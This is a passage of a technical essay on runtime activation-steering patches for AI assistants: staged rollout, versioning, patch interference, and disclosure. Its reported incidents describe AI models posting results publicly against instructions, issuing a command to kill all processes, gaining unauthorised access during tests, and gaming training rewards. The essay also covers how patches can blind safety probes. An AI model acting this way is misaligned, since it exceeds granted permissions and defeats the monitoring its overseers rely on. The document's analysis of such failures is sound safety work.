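At the first step, a patch with no side effects would produce about 500 refusals, and the number would rarely exceed 567 by chance. This step can't show whether the patch works, because the team would expect only two harmful conversations without it. At the second step, the team would expect 20 harmful conversations without the patch and five with it. If the patch had no effect, there would be about a 1% chance of finding ten or fewer, provided the monitor catches every case.

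Releasing the patch in steps leaves more users exposed to the original fault. Over the first 90 minutes, an immediate release to everyone would prevent 450 harmful conversations, while the staged release would prevent about 90. But if the patch doubled the refusal rate, half an hour at full release would add 50,000 refusals, compared with 500 at the 1% step.

The limits should be fairly loose if the team watches many measurements. If it checks 20 measurements at each of the first three steps, and each limit is two standard deviations above normal, a harmless patch has about a 75% chance of crossing at least one limit by luck. At three standard deviations, as in the refusal limit above, the chance is about 8%. Both figures assume that the measurements vary independently. The team should also compare patched and unpatched users over the same half hour, since traffic changes during the day.

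User approval is as poor a measure of this patch as it was of the sycophantic GPT-4o, because a patch that successfully reduces flattery may well lower the share of thumbs-up ratings.

Engineers need a switch that removes only the patch. If they had shipped it together with a new system prompt and a classifier update, they would have to undo all three or prepare another release to withdraw it. With a separate switch, the prompt edit stays in place when the patch is removed, and harmful outputs return to 400 an hour instead of 1,000.

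After engineers replace the patch with the lasting fix, conversations already under way still contain answers the patched model wrote. Serving software usually also keeps intermediate results for text the model has processed, to avoid computing them again, and in these conversations some of those results were computed with the patch on. Engineers can clear the stored results and have the model process the text again, which temporarily adds load to the servers, but the old answers stay in the conversation.

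### Version numbers, owners and expiry dates

A patch's version number should identify the vector, the layers, the strength, the gate and the model it was built for. Changing any of these creates a new version that needs new tests. If the company also logs the version with every answer, it can check whether a complaint came from someone who had the patch. This would probably have helped Anthropic tell apart its three overlapping changes to Claude Code.

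The owner is the person who watches the measurements after the release and decides what happens next. Without a named owner, this job can easily go undone, because the researchers who built the patch overnight will go back to their other work.

The owner of a patch should treat its expiry date as the deadline for deciding whether to renew, replace or remove it. The patch shouldn't switch itself off on that date, because the fault would then return without warning. Before deciding, the owner should test the model without the patch to see whether the fault is still there, and with it to see whether the patch still works. In the 24-hour example, the owner should remove the patch at hour 24, when the rollback finishes. If there is no sound earlier version to roll back to, the patch may have to stay until the next model.

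That can be a long time, as one of Anthropic's prompt fixes shows. In its system card for Claude Fable 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported a regression in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Among other faults, the model too often offered substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute. Anthropic updated the system prompt of its own app, claude.ai, before release and put off correcting the behaviour in training until later models. The system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, published in September, reports scores for the share of simulated conversations in which the model responded appropriately throughout.

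| Model | No system prompt | With the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 58% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 60% | 94% |

The margins of error are as wide as 14 points, but the prompt clearly still accounted for most of the improvement three months later. Training had helped with one of the faults, since Fable 5.1 suggested the disputed substitutes less often. The model still tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping, which the first prompt edit had not fully corrected either, so Anthropic added more text to the prompt. Anthropic encourages companies that use the model through the API to write similar safeguards.

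A review can also narrow a fix that was too broad. Anthropic had favoured wide coverage over precision in Fable 5's classifiers to launch the model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Before the update, many people who asked ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results were probably getting answers from the weaker model.

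### When several patches are active

Patches that work well alone can interfere with each other. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which adding several steering vectors at the same layer could be destructive, while adding them at separate layers worked better. One group it covers found that success depended strongly on which layers and strengths were used, and had to search for good settings separately for each model and behaviour.

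In the earlier three-number example, the patch against flattery uses the direction (0.707, 0, 0.707) at strength −2. Suppose patients also complain that the assistant is curt, and the provider adds a patch for warmth along (0.6, 0.8, 0) at strength 2. The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.424, so the warmth patch raises the flattery score by 2 × 0.424, or about 0.85. The total change in the score is then −1.15 instead of −2. In general, if two patches have directions *u* and *v* of length 1 and strengths *α* and *β*, the change along *u* is *α + β(u · v)*.

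The formula requires directions of length 1. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) scales its vectors to length 1 so that the strength setting alone controls the size of each change. A provider should store its patches in the same form so that it can compare their strengths.

The provider could restore the full effect by raising the flattery patch's strength to −2.85. But when the warmth patch expires, the flattery patch's effect would be 42% stronger than intended. So the provider has to retest the remaining patches whenever it removes one, even though the switch turns off only that patch.

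Perpendicular directions avoid this conflict, but the total change to the activations still grows with each patch. Two perpendicular patches of strength 2 at the same layer move the activations by 2.83, which may be enough to make the text incoherent. Later layers also mix the changes in ways the formula does not capture.

A patch can also make a monitor unreliable. Suppose a probe flags flattery when the score exceeds 1.5. The token (4, 2, 0) scores 2.83 before the patch and 0.83 after it, so a probe that reads the patched activations will stop flagging it whether or not the answers have improved. The team should judge the patch by the text of the answers. It should also check any gate or safety probe that reads activations at or after the patched layer, because its threshold may no longer be right.

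The number of combinations rises quickly as patches are added. Four gated patches can be active in 15 combinations, depending on the conversation. Running the tests from the previous section on all of them, and on the unpatched model, would take about six hours of computing instead of 45 minutes. A provider could limit the number of active patches, or test only the combinations that occur often in real traffic. Expiry dates help by removing patches that nobody needs any more.

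### OpenAI's repair of a long-running model

A pause or a patch gives a company time to make a lasting repair. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes such a repair to an internal model that could work unaided on a problem for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

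OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company, and the model acted in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. Earlier models stopped at an obstacle and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case it posted results on a public website, although it had been told to share them only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

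Many of OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time. Over a long session, each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It found that improving the model's performance on these evaluations also made its behaviour safer in real use.

The company also trained the model further, in part because its models retained instructions less well during long sessions. It built a monitor that reviews the entire session and can pause it and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

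To check the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity, but it published no counts. At least one of the missed actions seems to have been low severity partly by luck. The model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

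OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not attempt the same bad action when a case is replayed, because its answers vary by chance and engineers cannot reconstruct the original situation perfectly. If nothing bad happens in a replay, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have tried. If the model tries in 30% of replays, 20 replays will contain about six attempts. Even if the monitor catches all six, it could still miss as many as 39% of attempts in the long run. A team should replay each case many times, count only the runs in which the model tries the action, and run the same cases without the new safeguards for comparison.

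OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards, though a few weeks of limited use would not reveal a rare failure. It had deliberately made the safeguards cautious at first and was still adjusting them to interrupt people less often.

OpenAI gives no dates for the pause. Containing the problem took one decision, but repairing it took new evaluations, more training, new monitoring software and a trial of the result, which would take even a well-prepared company weeks.

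### Several weeks for a classifier

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes how the company paused some of those tests and built a classifier for its test environments. When a model tries to escape the environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

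For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise during training. It built a similar classifier for these environments, modified so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting manual review or an updated classifier.

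Sangfor's 16-hour update was much faster, but Sangfor was retraining an existing classifier with an established process, while Anthropic had to build new ones and put them into its training system. OpenAI and Anthropic could also wait, because their pauses mostly delayed their own work. The insurer can hardly withdraw its assistant from patients for several weeks, so a prompt edit or an activation patch might have to hold that long.

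Anthropic's classifier contains the behaviour but does not remove its causes. In a preliminary investigation, Anthropic found that the models may have interpreted signs that a system was real in a way that let them keep believing it was simulated, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments, which reward a model for cheating, contributed to this.

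It had been working on that problem well before the incidents. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of the environments, and reinstated those only after fixing them. Some flawed environments still got through, sometimes because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false positives.

Faults take much less work to fix when they are caught during training. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. The company went back to a version saved before the behaviour appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the training environments so that the model would not learn it again.

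### Disclosure and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

Users can see when a service has paused and can usually see a refusal, but an activation patch may change an answer without any visible sign. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 started a public dispute about such hidden changes. The model had a safeguard that quietly weakened its help with developing frontier AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. The safeguard used tools similar to those of a runtime patch on a public product, but it was not a runtime patch because it restricted an ability instead of correcting a fault.

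The original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), listed "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (training a small number of weights, as LoRA does) as examples of Anthropic's methods. The list does not show which method Anthropic used on live traffic. If Anthropic used steering vectors, it had already solved much of the engineering problem of steering a large commercial model.

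Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 3,000 conversations an hour on the example service. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began within hours of the release. Critics included AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage". Users already received a notice when Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity safeguards switched them to a weaker model, so Anthropic could have given one here too.

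By 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. On 11 June it revised the system card and recorded the change in its changelog. Flagged requests would now go to the older Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice each time.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for originally hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the developer needs time to make it robust, whereas a hidden one can have a narrower target. Hiding it let Anthropic release it quickly with very few false positives. The company now considers this the wrong trade-off. According to Goldman, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

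Secrecy may therefore save hours during an incident, but it makes the patch's mistakes harder to find. Users can complain about a refusal, but if they get a slightly worse answer, they may blame their own question or act on the answer. Such mistakes can be serious. Early prototypes of Anthropic's hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Claude Mythos 5, so the company monitored the model for signs of distress. It found no increase in the version it launched.

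A provider can disclose a patch without helping attackers. It could publish the fault, the kinds of conversation the patch affects, the start and expiry dates and any known side effects, while keeping the vector and the gate's threshold private. If a jailbreak is still spreading, it could leave out the details of the fault until the patch reaches everyone.

The public needs this information, and so does the insurer, because it tuned its prompts and tests to the unpatched model. When Fable 5's safeguards block an API request, the response gives the category of refusal, and the customer can choose whether to send the request to another model. A provider could similarly label every answer the patch has changed with the patch's version number. The insurer could then compare patched and unpatched answers in its own records, and might find a side effect that the provider's tests missed.
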